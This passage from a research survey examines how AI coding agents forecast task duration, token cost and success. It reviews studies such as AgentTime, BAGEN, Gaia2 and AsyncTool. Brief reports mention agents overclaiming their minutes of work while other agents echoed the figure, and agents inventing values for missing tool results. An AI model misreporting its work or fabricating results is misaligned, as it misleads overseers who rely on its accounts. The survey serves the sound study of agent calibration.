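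GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 pairs right. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that the model judges duration by apparent difficulty, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The other three models got 5 or 6 pairs right, which is what guessing would produce. If all four models had been guessing, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one scored 2 or lower. Also, the two times differed by less than 10% in four of the pairs.

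If agents do judge time by difficulty, their estimates could be furthest off on tasks that depend heavily on other actors, such as an easy fix that waits a day for approval.

A small additional test gave agents with tools six tasks, such as building a web page and debugging a project. GPT-5 completed all six, each in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times too high. GPT-4o completed only two. It ran for about ten minutes on each of the four it failed, and three of its four forecasts for those tasks were too low. When asked afterwards how long these runs had taken, it gave answers such as 30 seconds.

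Six tasks are too few to support a general figure, and both models are old. But GPT-4o's results suggest that it helps to analyze failed runs separately. An agent that forecasts the time it needs to succeed can run far past its forecast when it gets stuck, and averaging these underestimates with overestimates from successful runs can hide both. In the August study, the overestimates remained even without the runs that scored below 95%. On the other runs, Fable 5's forecasts were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long.

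### Why the forecasts run high

Agents may base their time estimates on how long people take. Martin Monperrus argues in *Coding agents sense of time* that language models learned how long software takes from blog posts, project plans and textbooks, which describe human work. In his example, Claude Code planned three to four weeks for a feature and then finished it in eleven minutes. People share cases like this because they are striking, and the average errors in *AgentTime* were far smaller. A plan with weekly phases may also be a forecast for a human team, since nobody specified who would do the work.

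Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how much a model's time forecast depends on who it is told will do the task. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's forecasts were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10%. Both models expected to be slightly faster than a frontier AI agent. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a large programming-language project, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a human.

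These answers rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which an agent repeats a human duration as its own. But an agent could still start from a human duration and shorten it too little. The results across task lengths fit this. On short tasks, where the August study found the largest overestimates, the two models predicted they would be no faster than people. On long tasks, they predicted they would be about ten times faster, and some of those forecasts matched the real runtimes.

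The human durations may themselves be wrong. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long experts would need for various tasks. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, the models ranked the tasks roughly correctly by duration but overestimated how long they would take. On a set of software fixes, their forecasts varied too little between short and long tasks. The cybersecurity comparison is somewhat harsh on the models because it used the time of the first person or team to solve each challenge, and a typical expert would be slower.

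Another explanation, from Garikaparthi, is that a model has no information about its own speed. The same 200 tokens (pieces of words) might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. The three agents in *AgentTime* had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in half Fable's time. Forecasts also seem not to depend much on the harness. In the August study, Fable 5's forecasts in Claude Code and Codex were within 20% of each other. But when Fable 5.1 later worked to requested times, its runs were typically 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. That comparison involves a newer version of Fable and two different providers, so it is only suggestive.

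Two models' time forecasts fell relative to the actual time when the models reasoned more. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest, which Garikaparthi attributes to longer runs. Qwen3-8B produced three to five times as much text in its optional thinking mode, and its median forecast fell from 78% to 59% of the actual time. Garikaparthi concludes that the model ignores its own reasoning time. But if the runs lengthened in proportion to the text, unchanged forecasts would have been only 16% to 26% of the actual time, so the model must have raised its forecasts, though not enough.

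An agent's ignorance of its own speed can explain why its forecasts are wrong, but not why they are usually too high. The agent may also be basing its forecasts on how long the work takes humans, who are slower. How difficult a task looks could matter too, by determining which human duration the agent uses. None of the experiments cleanly separates these explanations, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave the cause open.

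Supplying missing information is a simple way to test whether its absence caused an agent's bad estimates. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how much it had overestimated the time for one task, then gave it five new ones. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times before the feedback to 2.3 times after, though individual forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four. Some of the improvement may have come from the change of tasks. A better test would give two groups of sessions the same tasks but give only one group the feedback.

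### What one total cannot show

The agents in these studies spent little time waiting for anyone else. In the August study's first ProgramBench runs, they spent more than 80% of the runtime generating text, not waiting for tools. The work also did not need a colleague's approval. The results therefore mostly show how agents forecast their own work, and they give no reason to expect that agents also overestimate the parts that depend on others.

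An agent that forgets a wait may also overestimate its own work by as much or more, as in the earlier bug fix example. So a total time estimate that is right, or even too high, may still leave out a whole part of the task.

To find errors in an agent's time estimates, a tester has to ask for separate forecasts of the agent's own work and its waiting time, then compare each with the record of the run. Harnesses usually log when each tool call starts and ends, so most of the necessary data already exists. The log has to include these times, not just the length of each wait, because an agent may keep working while its tests run. For example, an agent may correctly forecast ten minutes of work and ten minutes of tests, but wrongly add them up to 20 minutes when the two overlap and the run takes 12.

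## How to check an agent's estimates of cost and success

An agent can forecast a task's duration correctly and still be badly wrong about its cost or its chance of success. In the earlier bug fix example, the approval took three hours but added nothing to the bill. A run can also finish on time and within budget but produce code that fails its tests. A tester therefore needs the provider's count of billed tokens to check the cost estimate, and a test result or a reviewer's decision to check the estimate of success.

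The agent should also update its forecast during the task. It learns things it could not know beforehand, such as that a library is missing, and whoever pays for the run has to decide whether to let it continue.

### Asking again at every turn

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step test that requires a new forecast after every turn (one round of reasoning, action and result).

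1. The agent works through a task with no budget constraint. The testers record each turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. For every turn except the last, the testers show the same model the recording up to that point, a summary of what the run has used so far, and a budget.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound for the remaining cost, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the run can no longer succeed within the budget.
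4. The testers compare the answer with what the rest of the recorded run cost and whether it succeeded.

A forecast requested after the run cannot change the run, and the tokens spent on forecasting do not count toward the task's cost. *TokenCast* (2026) also updates its forecast of the total after each model call.

This design is weak because it takes the correct answer from a single recording. If the run eventually fails, every earlier "feasible" verdict counts as wrong, even one made when the agent had a 60% chance of success. It would be fairer to ask for a probability, or to continue several runs from the same point and count how many succeed.

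Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models did little or no reasoning before they answered, and newer models have overtaken all five. The table lists the four environments. For successful runs, they calculated how often each model's range contained the true cost, and the last column gives the lowest and highest of those shares.

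| Environment | What the agent does | What it forecasts | Ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | Tokens, with a limit of 2,500 | 9–46% |
| Search-R1 | Searches documents to answer a question | Tokens, with a limit of 3,500 | 0–37% |
| SWE-bench | Fixes real issues from GitHub projects | Tokens, over up to 160 turns | 7–44% |
| Warehouse | Manages stock and cash for an electronics distributor | Dollars, weeks and storage space | 17–50% |

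The agents that solved the most tasks did not always give the best forecasts. On Search-R1, Opus answered 76% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 71%, but 37% of Sonnet's ranges contained the true cost, compared with 23% of Opus's.

### How the scoring rule treats wide ranges

When a run succeeds, each range gets a score of

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

if it contains the true cost, and 0 if it does not. The score cannot fall below 0, and an answer of "impossible" also scores 0. Suppose 1,000 tokens remain. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is as wide as the cost itself, and a range of 1,010 to 1,050 scores 0 because it misses.

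This rule rewards ranges that often miss. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the agent will use between 500 and 1,500 more tokens, with every number in that range equally likely. The range with the best expected score runs from about 960 to 1,500, and it contains the true number only 54% of the time. The models did not see the formula, but they were prompted to give ranges "as tight as possible" that still covered the true number, without being told how often the ranges should cover it. The low shares in the table are therefore not enough to show that the models were badly calibrated. To measure coverage, a tester should ask for a range with a stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the true number.

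### Low forecasts and late warnings

Lin and colleagues report that when a model's estimated range missed the actual value, the range was more often too low than too high. This held at every stage of the run in all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, although in one chart caption they claim it only for most models. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and Opus and Sonnet the least. The results show how often the ranges missed in each direction, but not by how much.

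The test may exaggerate the optimism in two ways. First, it counts every forecast, apparently including those on runs that later failed. An agent that correctly forecasts the cost of finishing will look too optimistic if the run then continues without progress until it reaches its limit. Second, the prompts state the limit, so a model that rates the task as still feasible has to give a range that fits within what is left.

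The models' judgments of whether a run could still succeed sometimes improved as the run went on and sometimes got worse. Lin and colleagues score these judgments with macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies successful runs and how well it identifies failed ones. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40% on its first judgments and 62% on its judgments from all turns. On SWE-bench, Qwen scored 48% on its first judgments and 35% on those from all turns.

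Warnings of failure came late. In failed runs, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this optimism is reasonable, because Opus solved 72% of the SWE-bench tasks, so predicting success would usually be right. But Qwen solved only 7% of the Sokoban puzzles, and its first verdicts scored about the same as calling every puzzle feasible would have.

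### What stopping early would save

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run when the model first answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table shows the savings for each model.

| Model | All four environments | SWE-bench only | Warehouse only |
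|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 20% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 29% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 45% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 51% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 7% | 85% |

Much of the highest overall saving, GPT-5.2's 64%, came from the warehouse task. GPT-5.2 saved no more than 31% in any of the other three environments. On Search-R1, where runs last only a few turns, three of the five models saved nothing.

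The warehouse task also produced 97% of the false alarms, in which a model answered "impossible" during a run that succeeded. SWE-bench produced none. Early stopping therefore seems to lose fewer successful runs for coding agents than the overall figures suggest, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed SWE-bench runs. The savings from early stopping also don't account for the compute used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

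### Tokens and warehouse resources

Lin and colleagues distinguish an internal budget, the tokens the agent uses for computation, from an external budget, the resources its actions commit. In the warehouse task, the agent orders electronics from factories, has them shipped, and supplies five retailers over roughly five months. It must forecast how much more money, time and storage space the run will use.

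This external budget differs from the part of a task that depends on other actors. Retailers' demand and delivery times affect the results, but much of the spending and storage follows from the agent's own orders. The agent hardly needs to forecast the remaining weeks, because every run lasts the same number of turns and it can subtract the turns already taken.

It would be interesting to compare how optimistic the models were about tokens and about warehouse resources, but Lin and colleagues do not report this separately for each budget. Their appendix does show how wide the ranges were for each.

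Even separate bias figures for the Sokoban and warehouse tasks could not isolate the effect of depending on others, because the tasks differ in too many other ways. The Sokoban forecast is in tokens, and the warehouse forecast is in dollars, weeks and storage. In the Sokoban prompt, the model is asked whether "you" can finish, while in the warehouse prompt it is asked to evaluate a historical run. A Sokoban run fails if the agent does not solve the puzzle. A warehouse run fails if it does not meet the cash targets and budgets, which Lin and colleagues set so that half of the recorded runs would meet them. Isolating the effect of dependence requires two versions of one task that differ only in who controls a step.

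In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the midpoint of the model's range with a simple baseline, the average use per turn multiplied by the number of turns left. The models were usually more accurate than the baseline about storage space, especially early in a run, but the baseline was often just as good for spending. A tester can run the same comparison on any agent. If the agent's forecasts are no more accurate than the baseline, they add little.

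### Forecasting the bill for a coding task

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict how many tokens they would need for each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The models could explore the code and run existing tests before answering, but they could not start on the fix. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the average of four real runs.

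The forecasts were only weakly correlated with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens (the text a model writes). All eight models underestimated both output tokens and input tokens (the text a model reads), and the error was worse for input.

Input is hard to forecast because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, then *n* turns require the model to read

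*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 20 turns require 420,000 input tokens and 40 turns require 1.64 million. An agent that expects half the turns it will need therefore forecasts only about a quarter of the input. Providers charge much less for text the model has already read, but this text was still the largest part of the bill in Sonnet 4.5's runs.

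Tool output adds to this cost too. For example, a long test report enters the history and makes every later turn more expensive. Part of the underestimate could therefore come from the part of the task that depends on other actors. Bai and colleagues did not separate tool output from the rest of the input when they scored the forecasts, so their results cannot confirm this.

The prompt contained a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which could have pulled the models' answers toward that figure. Bai and colleagues checked this by removing the example. Without it, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably, and their forecasts were worse. The forecasts fell further below the true figures, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

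No forecast could have been very precise, because the most expensive of the four runs for the same model and task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Experts' ratings of how long a task would take a person also predicted token use poorly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

### Confidence before, during and after

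Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to forecast their success on 100 difficult coding tasks. A separate session of the same model made each forecast. Before the task, it could read the code but not run it. During the task, it saw the agent's work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. In a second version of the review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs first. The table compares the average forecasts with the actual success rates.

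| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

When Gemini reviewed its finished work, it predicted a 77% success rate but had achieved 22%, the widest gap among the standard reviews. Its forecasts before the task were even further off. Claude's forecast three quarters of the way through the task is the only underestimate in the table.

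The models became less confident during the task, but this did little to identify the runs that would fail. The average confidence levels for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 during the task, where 0.5 is chance. All three models separated the two slightly better before the task than in the standard review afterwards. These differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but if they are real, a plausible-looking change may have reassured the reviewer.

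Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, at about twice the cost of a standard review. For GPT, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad changes by almost the same amount, so a statistical correction of the original forecasts gave better calibration. But a correction cannot make the forecasts better at distinguishing good changes from bad ones. GPT's standard reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, so even the corrected forecasts would be a poor guide to which changes to check.

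Kaddour and colleagues also asked two of the models to review each other's work on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own changes a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's changes higher, perhaps partly because they were better, since GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment. The result does not suggest that models always rate their own work above another agent's.

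*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65% and predicted failure much better than it had at the halfway point.

Confidence does not always fall during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself for estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate session and told it to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear which difference affected the results. A tester should therefore keep the question and the session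 the same when comparing estimates from different stages of a task.

### From forecasts to decisions

A wrong forecast matters most when it changes what the agent does. Barkan and colleagues tested for this effect by offering models nine coding contracts, one at a time. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code passed the tests and losing $1 if it failed. It learned the result of each contract it accepted. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

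The models mostly accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above a fairly stable threshold. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts they could not fulfill. Some learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often and roughly broke even.

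Better forecasts are not enough, because agents don't always act on them. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stopped querying a failing search source even after judging its results useless. Telling them their budget mostly made them stop at the deadline. A rule that the harness enforced raised the success rate in most of the tests. A tester should therefore record both the forecast and the action that follows it.

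The same applies when the obstacle is outside the agent's control. When *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) cut off internet access during coding tasks, agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to reach what they needed, and they wrote much more text than they did with access. Each retry can look sensible even when the task has become hopeless.

Known obstacles also solve a problem with recorded runs, because the tester knows that the task is impossible without outside help. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measures how often agents continue with tasks when they lack a necessary capability, and compares how many tokens they use when they stop early and when they fail late. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses barriers such as a read-only file system or an unavailable dependency, and marks the step at which the agent has enough evidence that it needs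 help. An agent gives up too soon if it stops before this step and persists too long if it continues after it. Without this distinction, an agent that quits at the first error would appear to predict failure very well.

### Why minutes run high while tokens run low

Agents look pessimistic when they overestimate how many minutes they will need, but optimistic when they underestimate how many tokens they will need and overestimate their chance of success. Several differences between the studies could explain this conflict.

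Differences between models don't fully explain why some forecasts are too high and others too low. GPT-5's time forecasts were about seven times too high in Garikaparthi's tests, but its token forecasts were too low in those of Bai and colleagues. Task length may account for part of the gap, since Garikaparthi's tasks took seconds and SWE-bench tasks take many turns. However, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included long software projects in their tests and still found that time forecasts were mostly too high.

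Differences in reasoning settings cannot explain the conflict either. In Garikaparthi's tests, more reasoning lowered time forecasts relative to the actual time, yet Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found overestimates even at the maximum setting. Lin and colleagues found underestimates even though they tested models with little or no reasoning, which should have kept token use down. If the settings had been the same, the results would probably have differed more.

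The prompts may matter more. The token limits in Lin and colleagues' prompts could have lowered the forecasts, but Bai and colleagues set no limit and also found underestimates. Time forecasts depend heavily on whose time the prompt asks about, but nobody appears to have tested whether token forecasts vary in the same way.

The most promising explanation is that minutes and tokens measure different things. Suppose a task takes 40 turns of 10 seconds each, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a history that is included in the input every turn. The run lasts just under 7 minutes and uses 1.64 million input tokens. An agent that expects 20 turns of one minute each will forecast 20 minutes and 420,000 input tokens. The same plan therefore produces a time forecast three times the actual figure and a token forecast about a quarter of it.

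This agent expects too few steps and too much time for each. It may overestimate the time because it relies on how long people take, which is probably the source of many time forecasts. There is no familiar human figure for tokens. The agent may expect too few steps because it leaves out failed attempts and repairs, and an agent that does not expect those will also be too confident of success. Leaving them out would also explain why forecasts of output tokens are too low, which the repeated reading of the history cannot explain.

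This account fits the results, but none of these studies collected all the forecasts on the same runs. A tester could do so by asking one agent, in one harness, to forecast each run's number of turns, minutes per turn, input and output tokens, and chance of success. If the account is right, the agent will forecast too few turns and too many minutes per turn.

All of these errors can occur without the agent neglecting other people or agents, since it worked almost alone in nearly all of these tests. The errors could be quite different on a task that depends on other actors. If the 7-minute run above also had to wait a day for an approval that the agent left out, its time forecast would be about 70 times too low instead of three times too high, while the error in its token forecast would stay the same.

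## How agents handle slow tools, approvals and late replies

An agent that depends on a test suite or a reviewer spends part of its task waiting. To handle the wait well, it needs to forecast how long the tests or approval will take, work on something that doesn't need the missing result, and notice that time has passed so that it chases a late reply or rechecks old information. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could correctly forecast a three-hour approval, sit idle for all three hours, and then merge its change without checking whether a colleague had edited the same file in the meantime. Dependency neglect concerns forecasting, but most studies of waiting test how agents use a wait or whether they notice that time has passed.

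### What happens inside the harness

The model does not run while the harness carries out a tool call. When the model runs again, its history shows the result straight after the call, so a two-second test run and a two-hour one look the same unless the harness adds a timestamp or the test report gives a duration. This is why the agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests judged their own runtimes much worse without such clues.

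The harness also waits for the model. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran customer-service agents on Amazon's cloud and found a median wait of 2.7 seconds for each model reply. Each extra token the model wrote added about 19 milliseconds, while a longer conversation added no measurable time. Sreenivasa counts time spent waiting for either a model or a tool as blocked time. A forecast should treat the two separately, because the time spent writing a reply is part of the agent's own work and the tool's delay is not.

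A harness can handle a slow tool in several ways. With a blocking call, the agent waits until the tool returns. With polling, the call returns at once with a message that the job is still running, and the agent has to check again later. With notification, the harness calls the model when the result arrives, and the agent can do other work until then.

Polling raises the cost of waiting. In the earlier bug fix example, a three-hour approval added nothing to the bill, but an agent that polled every five minutes would make 36 checks. With a history of 50,000 tokens, the model would read at least 1.8 million tokens before anyone answered. Polling also adds a delay, because a reply that arrives between checks goes unread until the next one.

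An agent can hold resources even while it waits. Amazon's service for running agents, AgentCore, does not charge for processor time during a wait, but Sreenivasa found that it reserves a separate virtual machine for each conversation. By default, it releases the machine after 15 idle minutes. If an approval takes three hours, the machine will be released before the reply arrives, so the harness has to save the run's state elsewhere.

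### How long tools take

In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured the share of an agent's elapsed time that goes to tools. It was 16% on tau2-bench, where agents query company databases, 19% on GAIA, where they search the web, and 37% on BrowseComp, where they also read pages. The tau2-bench figure depends partly on the delay of at least two seconds that the researchers simulated. They also cite earlier work that found shares of 35% to 61%.

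These shares depend on the speed of the model as well as the tools. If the model in the BrowseComp runs worked twice as fast, the tools would take up 54% of the time instead of 37%, even though they were no slower. An agent should therefore forecast tool time in seconds, not as a share of the run.

The delays also varied enormously. On BrowseComp, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Suppose an agent expects to make 20 such calls and multiplies the median by 20. It forecasts 24 seconds of tool time. If slow calls occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 takes 70 seconds or more is

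1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Most runs would therefore spend at least three times as long on tools as the agent forecast. The mean call time is also far above the median. The slowest 5% of calls add at least 3.5 seconds to the mean, and the next 45% add at least 0.5 seconds, so the mean is at least 4 seconds per call and at least 80 seconds for the run.

This agent's plan leaves nothing out, and the agent knows the typical delay exactly. It still underestimates the time for the dependent part by a factor of more than three because it used the median delay instead of the mean. A tester who finds such an error should rule out this explanation before concluding that the agent neglected the dependent part. The agent may also lack the evidence it needs, since there is a 60% chance that none of its ten past calls was slow.

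An agent that notices time passing could, while it waits, correct its forecast of how long a call will take. If a BrowseComp call is still running after 1.19 seconds, the chance that it will take 70 seconds or more rises from 5% to 10%. But an agent that is blocked until the call returns cannot make this correction, because its model is not running.

A harness can sometimes shorten the wait for a tool by starting it before the agent calls it. In the system that Bai, Lv and colleagues built, a copy of the model predicts the next tool call while the model is still reasoning. If the prediction looks reliable, the harness starts the tool, and it uses the result only if the model then makes exactly that call. On GAIA, this cut the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th percentile from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. The study measured real waits but did not ask agents to forecast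 them.

### Estimates of real pauses

The closest thing to a comparison of estimated and real waits comes from AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies have worked together on computers since April 2025. *Your agents are not time aware* reports that these agents estimated working time accurately when they could see timestamps. But across 6,070 logged pauses that agents chose to take, the gap between estimated and actual time "more than doubles in geometric mean".

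That one sentence leaves open whether the agents overestimated or underestimated the pauses, and when they gave their estimates. An estimate made before a pause would test forecasting, while one made afterwards would test whether the agent noticed how much time had passed. An agent that chooses to pause may also partly control how long the pause lasts, but it can't control how long a reviewer takes. The logs show that agents misjudge idle time, but not that they neglect dependencies.

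Agents in the village also copied one another's estimates. After an agent saw another's figure, its own estimate was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed this within 25 seconds, and a third then used the same figure. The error was small, but the episode shows that when several agents agree on how long something took, they may all be repeating one estimate.

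### Working while a tool runs

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work on one job while waiting for a tool to return a result on another. Each of its 712 test cases gives an agent two or three unrelated jobs, such as comparing two files and commenting on a social media post. The agent can call one function per turn, and the result arrives only after a delay. The steps within each job must be done in a fixed order, so the agent should switch to another job while it waits and return when the result arrives. A case counts as solved only if the agent completes every job in it.

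The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, solved 38% of the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 32% and GPT-5 solved 31%. All of these models are now old. When Shi and colleagues lengthened the delay to two turns, GPT-4.1's score fell to 26%, but Qwen-Max's rose from 26% to 31%.

Waiting explains only part of these low scores. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual jobs but solved only 38% of the cases, mostly because every job in a case must succeed. If it failed at each job independently, it would have solved about 36% of the cases.

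The better evidence comes from testing the same models on the same cases with and without delays. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B solved 20.6% of the two-job cases when results arrived at once and 9.1% when they arrived late. On three-job cases, its score fell from 8.7% to 3.3%. The scores of two smaller models also fell by 35% to 70%. All three models are weak, so the effect may be a different size in current agents.

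Shi and colleagues describe several typical failures:

- The agent makes the next call in a job before the previous result has arrived.
- It invents a value that the missing result should have supplied.
- It forgets a job, often one that came early in the list.
- It confuses the jobs and calls a tool that belongs to another one.

An agent that carries on without a result is acting as though there were no wait. This may be dependency neglect, or the agent may have understood the delay but lost track of which result it needed. Switching between jobs often was not enough, since some small models did so and still scored badly.

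*AsyncTool* measures how well agents use the time they spend waiting. It counts delays in turns, not minutes, and doesn't require agents to estimate how long a result will take, so it cannot show whether they forecast waits well.

### Noticing that information has aged

Suppose an agent looks up a share price, and an hour later the user asks whether they can still afford the shares. The agent should look up the price again. If the question were about a published regulation, the agent could probably reuse its earlier answer. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell these cases apart.

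Cheng and colleagues wrote 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios and made three versions of each, which differed only in how long the user waited before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict and scored each model by averaging its success rates on cases that needed a new call and cases that did not. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

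Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical, and the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. Even when every message carried a timestamp, no model scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, including when people thought a new call was unnecessary.

The models mostly seem to have ignored the time. Fewer than 4% of the written reasoning traces from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. Telling the models how much time had passed hardly helped, so calculating it was not their main obstacle.

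Models also called tools more often in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. This would especially mislead an agent that waits for approval, because a three-hour wait can take up a single turn while three minutes of rapid tool calls take up many.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Small open models trained on some of the scenarios did much better on scenarios they had not seen. The weakness is therefore correctable, and newer models may have less of it.

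This study measures whether models notice that time has passed. It resembles a test of dependency neglect in one respect, because the models had the relevant information in their context and gave it too little weight. But the study didn't ask them for a forecast or include a comparison with their own work. An agent might recognize a stale price and still be unable to estimate how long a reviewer takes to reply.

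### Colleagues who reply late

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which other people act, or fail to act, while the agent works. The agent uses a simulated smartphone with email, chat, a calendar and other apps. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message can arrive while it is reasoning. The harness adds any new notifications to the model's context before each call.

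One task asks the agent to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day and find out who should order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order it. In another, if a friend writes back to suggest a different time for a property viewing, the agent has to update the calendar. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes the benchmark's time tasks as including deciding when to act and when to wait for a notification.

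GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. The clock runs while the model reasons, so a model that thinks for several minutes can miss a three-minute deadline even if its plan is correct. Stopping the clock while the model generates text helps to show whether it missed a deadline because it reasoned slowly or because it lost track of time.

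Gaia2 measures whether agents use a wait properly and notice when it is over. The user sets the three-minute deadline, so the agent doesn't have to forecast the reply. A tester could measure forecasting by removing the deadline, giving the agent each colleague's past reply times, and asking when the next reply will come. The simulation controls the replies, so the tester would know the right answer.

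### When to ask a busy person

People often answer late because several agents are waiting for their answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One has stopped to ask which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other has stopped to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person can answer only one question at a time.

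In their mathematical model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search existing records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can also submit a question. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, so an agent whose question is next in line waits 1/*a* periods on average. The records contain the answer with probability *p*, and if they do, each search finds it with probability *α*. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

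*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

This chance falls with each failure, because the answer looks less and less likely to be in the records. Suppose an agent has asked its question, the person is away, and the agent has no other work. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a search, *η* is the cost of the person's time to answer, and *w* is the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves both the answer and the expected wait. Wang and colleagues work through a case in which *w* and *η* are 1, *c* is 0.1, *p* is 0.6, and *a* and *α* are 0.5. The agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the person were available in only one period out of ten, it should continue until seven had failed.

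An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner than an idle agent would, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas searching the records takes time away from that work. An agent that asks only when it gets stuck loses the chance to work while it waits. In one example, when the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one unit of work left should ask at once.

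Wang and colleagues turned the model into a policy for several agents that share one person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average, and 18% less than always asking. They then had agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks. The agents did every step correctly, but the policy determined when they searched, worked or asked. The study therefore measures how much agents can gain by using waiting time well, not whether they would do so on their own. The policy also receives the person's availability as an input, so nobody has to forecast it.

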